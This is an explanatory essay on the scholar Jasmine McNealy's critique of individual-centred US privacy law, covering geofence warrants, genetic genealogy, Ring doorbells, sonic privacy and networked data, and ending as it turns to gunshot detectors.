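# Jasmine McNealy on privacy law and the surveillance of communities

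## Which privacy rules does Jasmine McNealy criticise, and where did the criticism begin?

Privacy law in the United States mostly gives rights to individuals. When someone looks at a person's secret, phone or account without permission, a court or regulator decides whether that person had a good claim to be left alone. Jasmine McNealy, a lawyer and communication scholar, argues that this approach leaves out groups, because data about one person usually involves other people too, and surveillance often falls on whole communities. McNealy criticises the legal tests and business rules based on this approach, including the assumption that anyone who has shared something, or clicked "agree", has given up the right to object.

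McNealy has a law degree and a doctorate in mass communication, with an emphasis on media law, from the University of Florida, and a first degree in journalism and Afro-American studies from the University of Wisconsin, according to the profile *Jasmine McNealy* from Florida's College of Journalism and Communications. McNealy is now a professor at Florida and directs a research hub there called Infrastructure for Communities, Ecology for Data. McNealy's privacy-related positions include two 2023 fellowships, one in technology policy at the Mozilla Foundation and one at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, and an association with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. McNealy was also a fellow at the research institute Data & Society and gave a talk there in June 2019 on "community as technology", which Data & Society's page *Jasmine McNealy* describes as "how social infrastructure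 steps in where government and civil society fail".

### Rules for sectors, rules for secrets

As of December 2026, Congress had never passed a general privacy law for private companies. Separate federal laws cover medical records held by doctors and insurers, school records, banks, and websites that collect data from children under 13. Coverage depends more on who holds the data than on what the data reveal, so a heart rate in a hospital file has federal protection that the same heart rate in a fitness app usually lacks. Around twenty states have filled part of the gap with broader consumer privacy laws.

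Where no sector law applies, the working rule is notice and choice, which lets a company collect data if it discloses its practices and the user agrees or does not opt out. No single statute sets this rule. It developed around the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A company therefore risks FTC action if it breaks its own posted policy, but often doesn't if it openly discloses a very permissive one. McNealy criticises this rule directly in later writing on consent.

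Courts use a different idea, the reasonable expectation of privacy, to decide whether a person's claim to privacy in a given setting deserves legal protection. It comes from *Katz v. United States*, a 1967 Supreme Court case about a bugged phone booth. Justice John Harlan's concurring opinion set out a two-part test, which requires that the person actually expected privacy and that society is prepared to accept that expectation as reasonable. The test belongs mainly to the law of the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. But judges use much the same language in private lawsuits, chiefly those over intrusion upon seclusion (prying into someone's private affairs) and public disclosure of private facts.

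In practice, much of privacy law has depended on sorting facts into public and private, with disclosure to anyone else counting as a step towards "public". In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people had no protected expectation of privacy in their bank records or the numbers they dialled, because they had handed that information to a company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Madell, writing as a law student in New York University's *Annual Survey of American Law*, quoted someone on an online discussion board who put the idea more bluntly, replying that nobody should post things they would worry about other people seeing.

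Judges have said much the same. In 2012 prosecutors in New York subpoenaed Twitter for the account data and posts of Malcolm Harris, an Occupy Wall Street protester. Harris objected, but the New York City Criminal Court held that a user with no "proprietary interest" in the account information had no standing to challenge the subpoena. Twitter then challenged it. In its second ruling, *People v. Harris* (2012), the court described Twitter as a public network for sharing and ordered the company to hand over most of the material. The first ruling made privacy depend on something like ownership, an idea McNealy rejects in her later work on data.

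### What Chatrie changed

The third-party doctrine has since weakened, most recently in a case that began with a robbery. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) recounts that a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 in May 2019. The police had no name, so they used a geofence warrant, which demands data on every phone near a place at a given time. Google first supplied records, without names, for 19 accounts within about 150 metres of the building. It then supplied fuller records of movements for nine of them, and finally the identities of three account holders, including Okello Chatrie.

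On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Chatrie v. United States* that the police had conducted a search when they obtained the data. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Justice Elena Kagan reasoned for the majority that people keep their expectation of privacy even when they opt into Google's location history, and do not lose it "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do". Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that Chatrie had no such expectation.

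The ruling builds on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which covered days or months of location records from phone carriers. The question in *Chatrie* was whether a few hours of data from a technology company would also be covered, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The period at issue was two hours, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026).

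The Court did not ban geofence warrants or approve this one. *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the majority left two questions to the lower courts: whether the police had probable cause, and whether the warrant was particular enough. The second matters most for anyone interested in groups. The Fourth Amendment, which *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection* (Bomboy, 2026) quotes in full, requires a warrant to describe "particularly" the place to be searched and the persons or things to be seized. A geofence warrant names no person and reaches everyone who happened to be nearby, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

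So *Chatrie* weakens one assumption that McNealy criticises, that sharing information with a company amounts to sharing it with the world. But it does so only against the government, because the Fourth Amendment does not bind private companies. Their data collection is still governed by notice and choice. The right that the Court recognised also belongs to each phone user individually, so the bystanders near the credit union have no joint expectation of privacy.

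### An archive of everyone's tweets

McNealy was working on the line between public and private well before these rulings. The occasion was Twitter's announcement in April 2010 that it had donated its archive of public tweets, from 2006 onward, to the Library of Congress. Users were then posting more than 50 million tweets a day. Baker, in *Ethical Considerations in Web 2.0 Archives*, pointed out that this was odd by the standards of archives, which usually receive papers from public figures who choose to donate them. Here a company gave away what millions of other people had written. The agreement's conditions included a written promise from researchers not to use the collection commercially, according to Sharma's summary in *Legal and Ethical Issues of Social Media Collecting*.

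In *The Privacy Implications of Digital Preservation*, McNealy (2010) considered whether those users could claim a right to privacy. McNealy wrote the paper for a symposium at Elon University, whose law review later published it. The paper examines whether a lawsuit against the archive, for public disclosure of private facts or for intrusion, would succeed under a theory by Lior Strahilevitz, a law professor at the University of Chicago.

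Strahilevitz (2005), in *A Social Networks Theory of Privacy*, began with inconsistent court rulings. Under Georgia law, a person could tell dozens of people something sensitive, perhaps even tens of thousands of strangers, and still sue over its publication. Under Ohio law, telling four co-workers was enough to lose the claim. Strahilevitz thought both courts were guessing at a factual question, namely how far the information would have spread if the defendant had done nothing. In this view, the law should treat information as private unless it would have spread widely anyway.

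The number of people who know a secret doesn't determine whether it will spread, because a hundred people in a support group may keep a secret even when two people elsewhere may be certain to reveal one. Strahilevitz wanted courts to look at where in a social network the information sits, who holds it, what they would gain by passing it on, what norms discourage them from doing so, and whether the fact means anything before someone combines it with other facts. The test also serves to prove causation, since a defendant who publishes what everyone was about to learn has caused little harm.

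Strahilevitz preferred this test to asking judges which subjects are private by nature. He reasoned that people disagree about that (some hide their politics and are open about sex, others the reverse), and that judges come from an elite whose sense of propriety may not match everybody else's. But a test based on how far information can be expected to travel gives less protection as copying and searching get easier, whether or not anyone wanted that. Waldman (2014), in *Privacy as Trust*, later proposed a different test, under which a disclosure stays private if made in a relationship of trust. A court would infer that trust from such things as shared experience and strongly overlapping networks.

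Applied to tweets, Strahilevitz's test supports arguments on both sides. Anyone could read a public tweet as soon as it was posted, so a court could easily call it public before the Library held a copy. But a remark that thirty followers saw in 2007 was probably not going to spread further, and a searchable archive combines information, which Strahilevitz counted as a separate factor. Even if the court considered a tweet private, the plaintiff would have to show that publication was highly offensive and that the public had no legitimate interest in the fact disclosed. Few tweets would meet those requirements. Most legal opinion of the time was also unsympathetic. Among the works that Sharma summarises, Stephen Henderson found no legitimate expectation of privacy in posts to the public web, but did find one in email and instant messages. Tara Breslawski thought it counterintuitive to expect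 social media posts to stay private, even from governments.

The archive's harder problem concerned groups, which neither privacy tort handles well. In a talk published by the Library of Congress, the archivist Bergis Jules recalled collecting tweets in 2014 about the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, over a police killing. One of the first bodies to ask for the data was a private security firm. Jules worried that the Library's far larger archive could be used against people who were already marginalised. Each of the Ferguson tweets was public, and on Strahilevitz's test probably no single author had a claim, but together the tweets could have given the firm a picture of a movement. *Archiving and Preserving Social Media at the Library of Congress* (Fondren and Menard McCune, 2018) describes how the Library's project came to a halt in late 2017.

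### Gossip and the exposed commenter

Strahilevitz treats other people mainly as people who might leak a secret. McNealy's later work with Michaela Devyn Mullis drew on a theory that gives them a larger role. Communication scholar Sandra Petronio's communication privacy management theory starts from people's belief that they own their private information and may control it. Someone who tells a friend a secret makes the friend a co-owner, and the two must then settle who else may know. When co-owners fail to agree on such rules, or break them, the result is what Montgomery College's *Communication Privacy Management Theory* calls "boundary turbulence". The textbook chapter *Communication privacy management theory* explains that the theory covers pairs and whole groups as well as individuals. "Ownership" here describes how people feel and behave, not a legal title.

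In *Tea and turbulence*, McNealy and Mullis (2019) used the theory to study Lipstick Alley, an online forum for celebrity gossip ("tea" is slang for gossip). They used autoethnography, in which researchers treat their own experience of a setting as evidence. They found three kinds of rule from the theory in how users shared, managed and discussed information: linkage (who is let in on the information), ownership (what rights and duties come with knowing it) and permeability (how much of it may pass outside). Gender and culture significantly influenced what people shared, and users' ideas about ownership shaped both the rules and the consequences for breaking them.

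The researchers studied only one forum, partly by participating in it, so the study cannot show how common such rules are. It is evidence against the idea that people who talk in public have no privacy rules. It is less useful for understanding whom the rules protect, since the celebrities discussed there have mostly confided nothing to the forum, and a community can be strict about its own members' information but quite relaxed about other people's.

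An earlier study by McNealy, published in 2017, examined what happens when an institution breaks rules that participants thought were in place. In 2010 the Cleveland *Plain Dealer* revealed that an anonymous account commenting on its website was linked to the email address of a local judge, Shirley Saffold. Some of the comments were about cases before Saffold. Her daughter said she had written the posts. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *Ohio newspaper voluntarily reveals anonymous blogger* that some experts feared the disclosure would scare off future commenters, while others put the public's right to know first.

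McNealy analysed how other commenters on the site reacted. They called privacy a significant issue and said the newspaper had violated its ethical duties, whatever its reasons, according to the study's abstract and the college's summary, *Jasmine McNealy Comments on Revealing Anonymous Sources and Identity Theft Protection*. Some threatened to delete their accounts or cancel their subscriptions. The student article *Media Doxing* has since cited the study as showing that readers "overwhelmingly" condemned the paper. A qualitative study of one incident can't support that claim, because the people who post after a scandal are not a representative sample of the readership. Rosenberry's *Users Support Online Anonymity Despite Increasing Negativity* (2011) does provide some outside evidence that the underlying attitude was common. It found that participants in newspaper forums blamed anonymity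 for the growing rudeness there, but that most still wanted to keep it.

The newspaper had probably done nothing unlawful. In *Cleveland newspaper unmasks anonymous commenter*, the law firm Brooks Pierce had no doubt that the site's registration system gave the paper the right to investigate and disclose who was behind the account, but thought it unwise to use that right. The commenters plainly did not think this settled the matter, as it would by the standard of notice and choice. They objected on behalf of someone else, whose comments some of them may well have disliked. McNealy returned to the episode in a 2018 article for a general audience on doxxing, which means gathering and publishing personal information about someone. According to the college's *Jasmine McNealy Authors Article on the Perils of Internet Doxxing* (2018), McNealy argued that much of what is online about a person is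 harmless until somebody works out how to put the pieces together.

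## Why does McNealy say that data about one person concerns a whole community?

McNealy (2020) argued in *An Ecological Approach to Data Governance*, a January talk at Data & Society, that personal details rarely belong to one person. Phrases such as "my data" and "your data" suggest a separate object with a single owner. McNealy proposed thinking instead of networked data, a representation tied to other people, labels and contexts. McNealy's article with the same title as the talk appears in the Notre Dame Journal of Law, Ethics & Public Policy's *Volume 37, Issue 3 (2023) Online Supplement*.

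The choice of metaphor matters to McNealy because it shapes the rules that people write for data governance, which include company policies as well as laws. A $50,000 Knight Foundation grant supported McNealy's research on how legislation, court rulings and private policies frame the use of data, according to the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Jasmine McNealy Comments on Data Governance and the Perceived Technology Neutrality*.

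### The case against ownership

Law students learn to think of property as a bundle of sticks, each a separate right that the state will enforce, such as the right to use a thing or to keep others away from it. McNealy starts with how people acquire these rights. Someone has to collect data before anyone can use them, which is why some scholars prefer the word "capta", meaning things taken. Under property law's old rule of capture, the first person to take possession of something from the wild becomes its owner. In the classic case, *Pierson v. Post* (1805), a New York court awarded a fox to the man who killed it rather than the man who had been chasing it.

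McNealy's main example is oil. If three neighbours live above the same underground pool of oil, one of them can drill, pump it all out and owe the other two nothing. If data work the same way, whoever builds the recording device owns the data and owes nothing to the people recorded.

This is better read as a warning about where the metaphor leads than as a description of current law, because American courts have not adopted a general rule that collecting personal data makes a company its owner. The oil example also partly works against McNealy, because it shows that legislators can make property law protect the neighbours. The rule of capture encouraged neighbours to drain fields wastefully, so oil-producing states limited it, for instance by regulating how close together wells may be.

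McNealy also objects to the history of property in the United States. Settlers and the Supreme Court stripped Native Americans of rights to land, the law treated enslaved African Americans as property, and women could not own things on the same terms as men. McNealy draws on the legal scholar Cheryl Harris, whose "Whiteness as Property" argued that American law protected the advantages of being white much as it protects ownership. In the discussion after the talk, McNealy extended the idea to statistics, where students learn to code men and white people as zero, the baseline, so that everyone else appears as a deviation.

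The statistical example is weaker than the history. Changing the baseline group doesn't change what a standard model predicts for anyone, although it affects which comparisons a researcher reports. But somebody who favours property rights could accept all of the history and conclude that everyone should now have those rights. McNealy's better point is that a property system protects whoever counts as the owner, and the owner of data could easily be whoever collects it.

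McNealy regards governments as among the worst abusers of data. She worries that making data property would give them another way to take it, through eminent domain, the power to take private property for fair compensation. This would probably make little difference, because police and prosecutors already get data with warrants and subpoenas, without paying for its value. Property rights might even help protect people's data from them. In *Carpenter*, the 2018 case on phone location records, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in dissent that records held by a company might still be the customer's own "papers" or "effects", which the Fourth Amendment protects by name.

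### What a cousin can give away

McNealy's strongest argument against data ownership, based on a criminal case, is that it gives no say to other people whom the data can help identify. GEDmatch is a genealogy site where people upload their DNA results to look for relatives. In April 2018 news broke that police had used it to find the man they suspected of being the Golden State Killer, who committed murders and rapes across California in the 1970s and 1980s. The suspect, Joseph DeAngelo, who pleaded guilty in 2020, had not put his DNA on the site, but a cousin had. McNealy points out that the cousin's upload was attached to everyone it could help identify.

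The site's own rules did little to protect them either. GEDmatch had around a million users at the time, McNealy estimated, and it changed its terms of service to mention disclosure to the police only after those users had submitted their DNA. The site later let users choose whether to allow police searches, but in November 2019 it emerged that a Florida judge had given a police officer access to the whole database, including people who had not opted in. Florida law already described DNA test results as the exclusive property of the person tested, but it made an exception for criminal prosecutions, so ownership did not protect the users or their cousins.

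In 2018 the geneticist Yaniv Erlich and colleagues studied how far this exposure extends, using DNA data from 1.28 million customers of a consumer testing company. They estimated that a search for an American of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative about 60% of the time. A database covering just 2% of a population could provide such a match for nearly anyone in that population. Investigators would still need family trees, ages and addresses to identify the person from that match.

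A 2023 security breach at the testing company 23andMe showed the same effect. Hackers used passwords stolen from other sites to get into about 14,000 accounts. They then used features that connect relatives to reach information on some 6.9 million people, nearly 500 for each account. Most of it was profile information, such as names and family relationships, rather than raw DNA.

These figures support McNealy's claim about networks better than the claim that data collection affects marginalised groups most. Erlich's 60% applies to people of European descent because they made up most of the customers. Police DNA databases, which hold samples from people who have been arrested or convicted, instead over-represent Black Americans. Who built a database, and why, determines which community it exposes, and McNealy's method is meant to bring out such details.

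### From a definition to a street in Shanghai

To replace the property metaphor, McNealy starts from an existing definition of data. The information scholar Christine Borgman defined data as representations of observations, objects or other entities that researchers use as evidence. McNealy finds this too narrow because it leaves out the network and because people besides researchers use data. She first revises it to "a networked representation or observation". The data's connections begin before collection, when someone decides what to record, about whom and under which labels, and they multiply as the data move around.

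A further revision defines data as "a system of networked representations or observations". The word "system" comes from the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who described representation as a way of arranging and classifying concepts and relating them to one another. McNealy told the audience that this sounded like an algorithm. On this view, a person's file records facts about them and also places them in categories alongside other people, which invites predictions based on the comparison.

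To govern data of this kind, McNealy proposes an ecological approach, which judges data collection by the people, institutions and social conditions connected to it. The talk set these out as four levels, one inside another:

- The microsystem holds the data themselves, such as one DNA profile.
- The mesosystem holds the relationships connected to them, such as the relatives who share that DNA.
- The exosystem holds institutions, including police forces, news media and civil society groups.
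- The macrosystem is the political, economic, legal and social environment around all of these.

The names match those in the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner's well-known model of child development. McNealy puts a piece of data at the centre, where Bronfenbrenner put a child. That is slightly odd for an approach meant to stop people from thinking of data apart from human beings.

McNealy told the audience that the diagram was "really too simple" because real ecosystems are messy. McNealy preferred a photograph of a rainy night in Shanghai, where people on a crowded street pass signs, shops and public buildings, all subject to laws and economic pressures that the camera can't show. The photograph conveys the idea, but a regulator can't do much with it. For practical use, McNealy offered four questions: whom the data represent, for what purpose, which major institutions are involved and with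 what effects, and in what political and social environment the collection takes place.

### The doorbell and the passer-by

McNealy applied the questions to Ring, the Amazon company that sells doorbells with motion detectors, cameras and microphones. When something sets off the detector, the owner gets an alert and a video. The video includes sound, which McNealy addressed separately in later work.

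McNealy says a Ring camera could see almost 30 feet into the street, so it recorded people who were just walking past as well as visitors at the door. Owners usually want to protect their house and deliveries, and McNealy accepts that most people think catching thieves is important. But Ring also published customers' videos for entertainment, and it ran a sponsored Twitter post that showed a woman's image and asked people in a particular zip code whether they recognised her. The people in such videos had not been convicted of anything.

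The institutions McNealy counted were Amazon, the news programmes that broadcast the clips and about 400 law enforcement agencies with ties to Ring. Police could keep footage indefinitely and share it with anyone. The environment was one of suspicion between neighbours. McNealy cited a report that many of the videos sent to police showed only a passer-by whom the homeowner had found "suspicious". A person could be permanently linked to a crime they had nothing to do with, and their face might be used to train facial recognition software.

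A property approach leaves out most of this because it treats the video as belonging to the doorbell's owner, who licenses it to Ring in perpetuity under the terms of service. The passer-by is not a party to the deal. McNealy's questions cover the passer-by too, but they provide no way to weigh that person's interest against a stolen parcel. The talk relied on news stories and examples, with no estimate of how often people in the videos come to harm.

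In 2023 Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that, among other things, it had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. In January 2024 it closed the tool in its Neighbors app that police had used to ask owners for footage. In 2025 it brought back a version, called Community Requests, through the police equipment maker Axon. It also planned a link with Flock Safety, which runs number-plate cameras, but dropped the plan in February 2026 after a Super Bowl advertisement provoked an outcry. The advertisement showed a neighbourhood's Ring cameras searching for a lost dog, and many viewers imagined the cameras being used to search for people.

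In December 2025, Ring also began offering Familiar Faces, which uses facial recognition to tell owners who is at the door. Owners choose whether to turn it on, just as they choose whether to answer a Community Request, but people walking past have no such control. These later developments support McNealy's criticism, even though some of the details from 2020 are out of date.

### Sorting companies by what they do

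Answering the question about institutions requires a way to distinguish between companies that hold data. McNealy (2021) offered one in *Hoarder, Handler, Bricoleur, Spy*, which sorts "information distribution organisations" by how they interact with information. The categories draw on information processing theory, which researchers have used to model human thinking. McNealy aimed to help policymakers decide which of these interactions to regulate or prohibit.

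*How Data is Collected and Used*, from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, explains the types with examples. Hoarders, such as Facebook and the credit agency Experian, collect large amounts of information and license it to others. Handlers, such as the search engines Google and Bing, help people find information and rank it without altering it. Bricoleurs make something new from many sources, as news organisations do when they turn records and interviews into a story. Spies collect information secretly, or under an agreement that the user may not fully understand. The example is Uber, which kept tracking people after they stopped using its service.

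Snapchat also appears as a spy, because messages it promised would vanish could be recovered. That example fits less well, since breaking a promise to delete something is different from collecting it in secret. The college describes the groups as "more of an ecosystem of behaviors" than a strict classification, and one company can easily fit several groups. Google is a handler when it ranks web pages, but in *Chatrie*, the geofence case, it held a store of location records that police could search, which looks more like hoarding. The typology is therefore more useful for regulating particular activities than for putting whole companies under one set of rules. It also mostly leaves out bystanders, because it sorts companies by how they treat information and not by whom the information affects.

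### Why not strengthen property rights?

After the talk, the anthropologist Sareeta Amrute, then Data & Society's director of research, asked what she called a hardball question. She wanted to know why someone who agrees with the whole critique would be wrong to think that the answer is stronger property rights. McNealy replied that property is "a limitation on your rights". In this view, treating personal data as property restricts how people can relate to themselves and how far they can keep organisations away from them. McNealy then returned to eminent domain.

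The reply is brief, and a sale illustrates the problem better than eminent domain does. Owners can usually sell what they own, and they then lose control of it. When 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' genetic data were among the most valuable assets it had to sell. Stronger ownership might have given each customer a veto or a payment, but it would have given nothing to relatives who had never been customers.

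Grimmelmann and Mulligan (2023), both law professors, defend property in data for a different reason. A car's owner can sue someone who destroys it, but it is far from clear that the law offers a remedy when someone deletes a person's family photos, because property law protects the disk and not the data stored on it. They propose that the law treat a person who controls a copy of data as possessing it, and hold anyone who wrongly interferes with that possession liable.

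This is a sensible answer to the problem of deletion, and McNealy's argument doesn't show that it is wrong. But it protects the person who holds the data, who may not be the person the data describe. If a Ring owner saved a video of a passer-by, the owner would possess it, not the passer-by. This answer conflicts with McNealy's argument only if possession also determines who may share the video and what they may do with it.

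Some property theorists would put more limits on owners. Roberts (2018), in *Progressive Genetic Ownership*, calls conventional economic theory "woefully incomplete" as an account of genetic ownership because it leaves out concerns such as privacy, identity and social justice. Roberts prefers progressive property, a school of thought that considers such values when deciding what owners may do, although she does not recommend it for every dispute over ownership. This is probably the best reply to McNealy from the property side, since it accepts that owners have duties to others. Its supporters would still have to decide who owns a genome that relatives partly share. In 2021, Maryland began protecting relatives more directly, without making them owners. The state began requiring a judge's approval for police searches of genealogy databases and, in most cases, written consent from any relative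 whose DNA investigators want to test.

Others would keep individual claims but have groups negotiate over them. The Institute for Family Studies' *Toward Associational Data Rights* (2026) proposes associations that would bargain with technology companies for their members. Companies would have to negotiate in good faith, with a neutral arbitrator to break deadlocks, and each association would owe its members duties of care and loyalty. The plan addresses the weak bargaining position of a single user facing a large company. Bystanders would benefit only if an association chose to bargain for nonmembers.

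The legal theorist Salomé Viljoen (2021) comes closest to McNealy's position and gives it a firmer basis. Viljoen distinguishes the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects their data from the "horizontal" relations between people who share some relevant feature. Companies profit from the horizontal relations because they can use what they learn from one group to decide how to treat similar people. An insurer might, for example, raise a stranger's premium based on data from other people with similar shopping habits. The stranger need not be a cousin or neighbour of anyone in the data, so Viljoen's theory covers many more cases than those like GEDmatch and Ring.

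Viljoen also says what makes data collection wrong, which McNealy's four questions leave open. She argues that it is wrong when it creates or worsens social inequality, and that the remedy is democratic control over data rather than more individual rights. By that standard, collecting data that affects people who never agreed to it could sometimes be justified, as when health records help stop an epidemic. McNealy also wants collective decisions, but the ecological approach has no comparable test for telling harmful networks from useful ones.

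A more basic objection is that data are the wrong thing to regulate. Some privacy scholars, including Daniel Solove, argue that the law should focus on how people use information and what harm follows, because the same fact can be trivial or dangerous depending on the setting. McNealy would agree that setting matters, but a definition that ties data to every label, relationship and institution around them gives a judge no obvious limit to apply, and almost anyone could claim a stake in almost any record. A rule about uses would be easier to apply. It could let a homeowner give police a video of a theft but forbid anyone to train facial recognition software on the passersby.

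## Why does McNealy want legal protection for the sounds people make?

Ring's doorbells record the voices of passers-by as well as their movements. In a later essay, *Sonic Privacy*, McNealy (2022) argued that American law should protect sonic data, meaning data that represent sounds and their mental or emotional effects. The term includes sounds too low or too high for people to hear (below about 20 hertz or above about 20,000), because machines can detect them. Machines can also extract information from an ordinary voice that people nearby would not notice. McNealy worries that people who know this will take less part in public life.

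### What sounds can reveal

Many of the essay's examples involve voices. Marketers use recordings from smart speakers and customer service calls to guess people's moods and personalities, employers use software to assess call-centre workers, and aid organisations collect refugees' voices to identify them. *Your Voice Gave You Away* (Ritter, 2021) cited press reports of software that screened calls to a health insurer for early signs of Alzheimer's disease, and of a large European bank that used voice analysis to sort its debtors by risk.

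McNealy also cites research on sounds that people make without meaning to. In one study, researchers identified people with 97.16% accuracy from tiny vibrations in their fingers. The result is less alarming because the study had only 41 participants and the device had to touch the finger and send vibrations through it, so it couldn't be used from a distance. Later research casts doubt on another of her examples, diagnosing COVID-19 from coughs. In 2024 Harry Coppock and colleagues published a large British study in which software that analysed coughs and speech did no better than asking people about their symptoms.

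In the ultrasonic examples, a shop or a video plays a tone that people can't hear, and an app with access to the phone's microphone recognises it. The company behind the app then knows where the phone is, or what its owner is watching. Matthews, in *How silent signals from your phone could be recording and tracking you*, described a phone and a Blu-ray player in one living room linking up through such signals. Daniel Arp and colleagues, whose 2017 study McNealy cites, found 234 Android apps that listened for tracking tones. They detected tones in 4 of 35 shops in two European cities, but none in television streams from seven countries. A right over the sounds people make fits this practice awkwardly, because the shop or video makes the sound. The tone reveals a location, so a good rule on location data would cover much of the practice.

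Some voice analysis may not reveal much. *Sonic surveillance*, by the digital rights group Access Now, distinguishes software that recognises words or speakers from software that guesses at traits such as gender, mood or mental health, and describes many of these guesses as bad science. McNealy mentions both exposure and discrimination as harms but doesn't separate them. A job applicant rejected because of an unreliable personality test loses the job even though the test has exposed nothing private. Better accuracy would help that applicant but make things worse for someone who wants to keep an illness private.

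### Five recordings and a wiretap law

McNealy supports her argument with five cases in which people sued journalists or broadcasters over recordings. In *Dietemann v. Time, Inc.* (1971), a man who offered medical treatments at home let in two people who worked for *Life* magazine and were posing as patients. They carried a hidden camera and microphone. A federal appeals court held that he had not accepted the risk of being recorded just by inviting them in. In *Wilkins v. NBC* (1999), two men who sold pay-per-call phone services talked business on a restaurant patio with NBC producers, who secretly recorded them. A California appeals court found that these men, by contrast, had no reasonable expectation of privacy, because they had spoken freely about business in a public place.

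These two rulings follow the usual distinction between private homes and public places. McNealy thinks that distinction fails in many everyday situations. Someone who takes a phone call in the street knows other people will overhear parts of it, but doesn't expect anybody to follow them and listen.

Two decisions of the California Supreme Court support McNealy's argument better. In *Sanders v. ABC* (1999), a reporter took a job as a telephone psychic and secretly recorded co-workers in an open office. The court held that the co-workers might reasonably expect nobody to record them even though colleagues could overhear them, because privacy need not be "absolute or complete". In *Shulman v. Group W Productions* (1998), a flight nurse wore a microphone for a documentary while treating a crash victim at the roadside and in a rescue helicopter. The court let the victim sue over the recording.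 McNealy concludes that whether another person could hear the sounds mattered less in these cases than what the speaker could expect that person to do with them.

Both rulings are narrower than this suggests. *Sanders* concerned a workplace closed to the public, and the court did not say that secret recording by journalists was always unlawful. In *Shulman*, the court rejected the patient's separate claim over the broadcast because the rescue was newsworthy. So someone may have a good claim over the making of a recording but not over its publication.

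The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). An unknown person intercepted a phone call between a teachers' union president and the union's chief negotiator, and the tape reached a radio host, who played it on air. The Court held that the First Amendment protected the host because he had taken no part in the interception and the call concerned a matter of public importance. McNealy concludes that liability can depend on how someone obtains a sound. But the same reasoning could help a company that buys recordings, since it too could say that it had intercepted nothing. The company's argument would be weaker than the host's because a profile of somebody's shopping habits is rarely a matter of public importance.

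Federal wiretap law is less helpful to McNealy's argument. It generally forbids people to intercept private conversations, but its one-party consent rule lets anyone taking part in a conversation record it without telling the others. The rule does not protect recordings made in order to commit a crime or a tort (a wrong for which people can sue). McNealy concedes that courts have mostly sided with the person who recorded. Judges have interpreted "party" broadly and have almost never found a harmful purpose.

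McNealy says these rulings contradict speakers' reasonable expectations, which *Sanders* and *Shulman* recognise. Part of the conflict is a difference between laws, because both cases came from California, where everyone in a confidential conversation must agree before anyone records it. McNealy could have pressed a different point, that the federal law protects communications and a cough or a heartbeat usually isn't one.

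### Hearing, listening and taking part

McNealy distinguishes hearing, which means encountering a sound passively, from listening, which means collecting and processing it for a purpose. A diner at the next table hears a conversation, while a producer with a hidden recorder listens to it. McNealy gives four reasons for treating organisations that collect sound as listeners. They go looking for data, sometimes before they know how they will use it. They can harm people with data from public places, as lenders have done by using zip codes to predict who will repay a loan. Their machines make permanent recordings of passing sounds. And they want profit or efficiency, while most people would rather stay obscure.

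The distinction explains why being overheard and being recorded feel different, but it is harder to use as a legal test. A hearing aid actively processes sound for a purpose, and nobody wants to ban it. The Future of Privacy Forum (2017) noted that a city sensor might recognise the pattern of a gunshot and alert the police without transmitting any audio. Such a sensor listens by McNealy's definition, but it need not keep anyone's words. McNealy doesn't rank the four factors, so a lawmaker would still have to decide whether to accept a device that processes sound for a purpose but stores almost nothing.

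McNealy wants the law to take account of the sounds that technology can pick up, and quotes *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which police had pointed a heat sensor at a house and the Supreme Court worried about leaving people "at the mercy of advancing technology". The case is a close analogy for using equipment to hear through a wall, and McNealy notes that researchers reported in 2022 that they could recover sound from light reflected off small shiny objects. The analogy is weaker in the street, because *Kyllo* concerned the home and a device that the public did not generally use, whereas almost everyone now carries a microphone.

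The essay then turns from court cases to democratic theory. It was part of a series called "A Healthy Digital Public Sphere", according to the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Jasmine McNealy Authors Essay on the Importance of Protecting Sonic Privacy*. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas used "public sphere" for the places, from coffee houses to newspapers, where people discuss public affairs. Media scholar Lincoln Dahlberg listed six conditions of visibility for such a sphere, and McNealy adapts three of them to sound. She calls this audibility, the choice of whether to be heard and which sounds to put into public life. Under her three conditions, people should be able to limit how others hear them, examine what powerful organisations do with their data, and act without outside coercion.

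On this account, constant recording does harm even if nobody misuses the tapes, because people change their behaviour when they feel watched. The evidence McNealy cites comes from other settings, such as medical studies whose participants acted differently because they knew researchers were observing them. It makes the effect plausible but can't show how many people speak less because of microphones.

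McNealy again moves from individuals to communities in this essay. It begins with each person's rights in their own sounds, and the five cases are about particular speakers. McNealy then says that respecting personal choice requires recognising that data are networked, and that policy should consider whether everyone implicated by a recording can assert their autonomy. McNealy also says that organisations should consult the communities most affected. None of the court rulings supports this move to communities, which rests on McNealy's earlier work on data.

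Early common law might offer a way to protect the sounds people make. *Eavesdropping* (2024) traces how it treated eavesdropping as a public nuisance, a wrong against the public at large, and proposes applying that idea to always-listening devices. A nuisance claim would fit McNealy's argument well, since it wouldn't depend on finding one speaker with a strong enough expectation of privacy.

### Microphones over a neighbourhood

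Gunshot detectors are a useful test of the community argument because they monitor a place rather than a person. McNealy cites only two law articles on them, so the evidence here comes from city auditors and other researchers. In the best-known system, ShotSpotter, microphones around a neighbourhood pick up a bang, and software estimates where it came from by comparing when the sound reached each microphone. An employee of the manufacturer, SoundThinking, reviews the audio and decides, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police.

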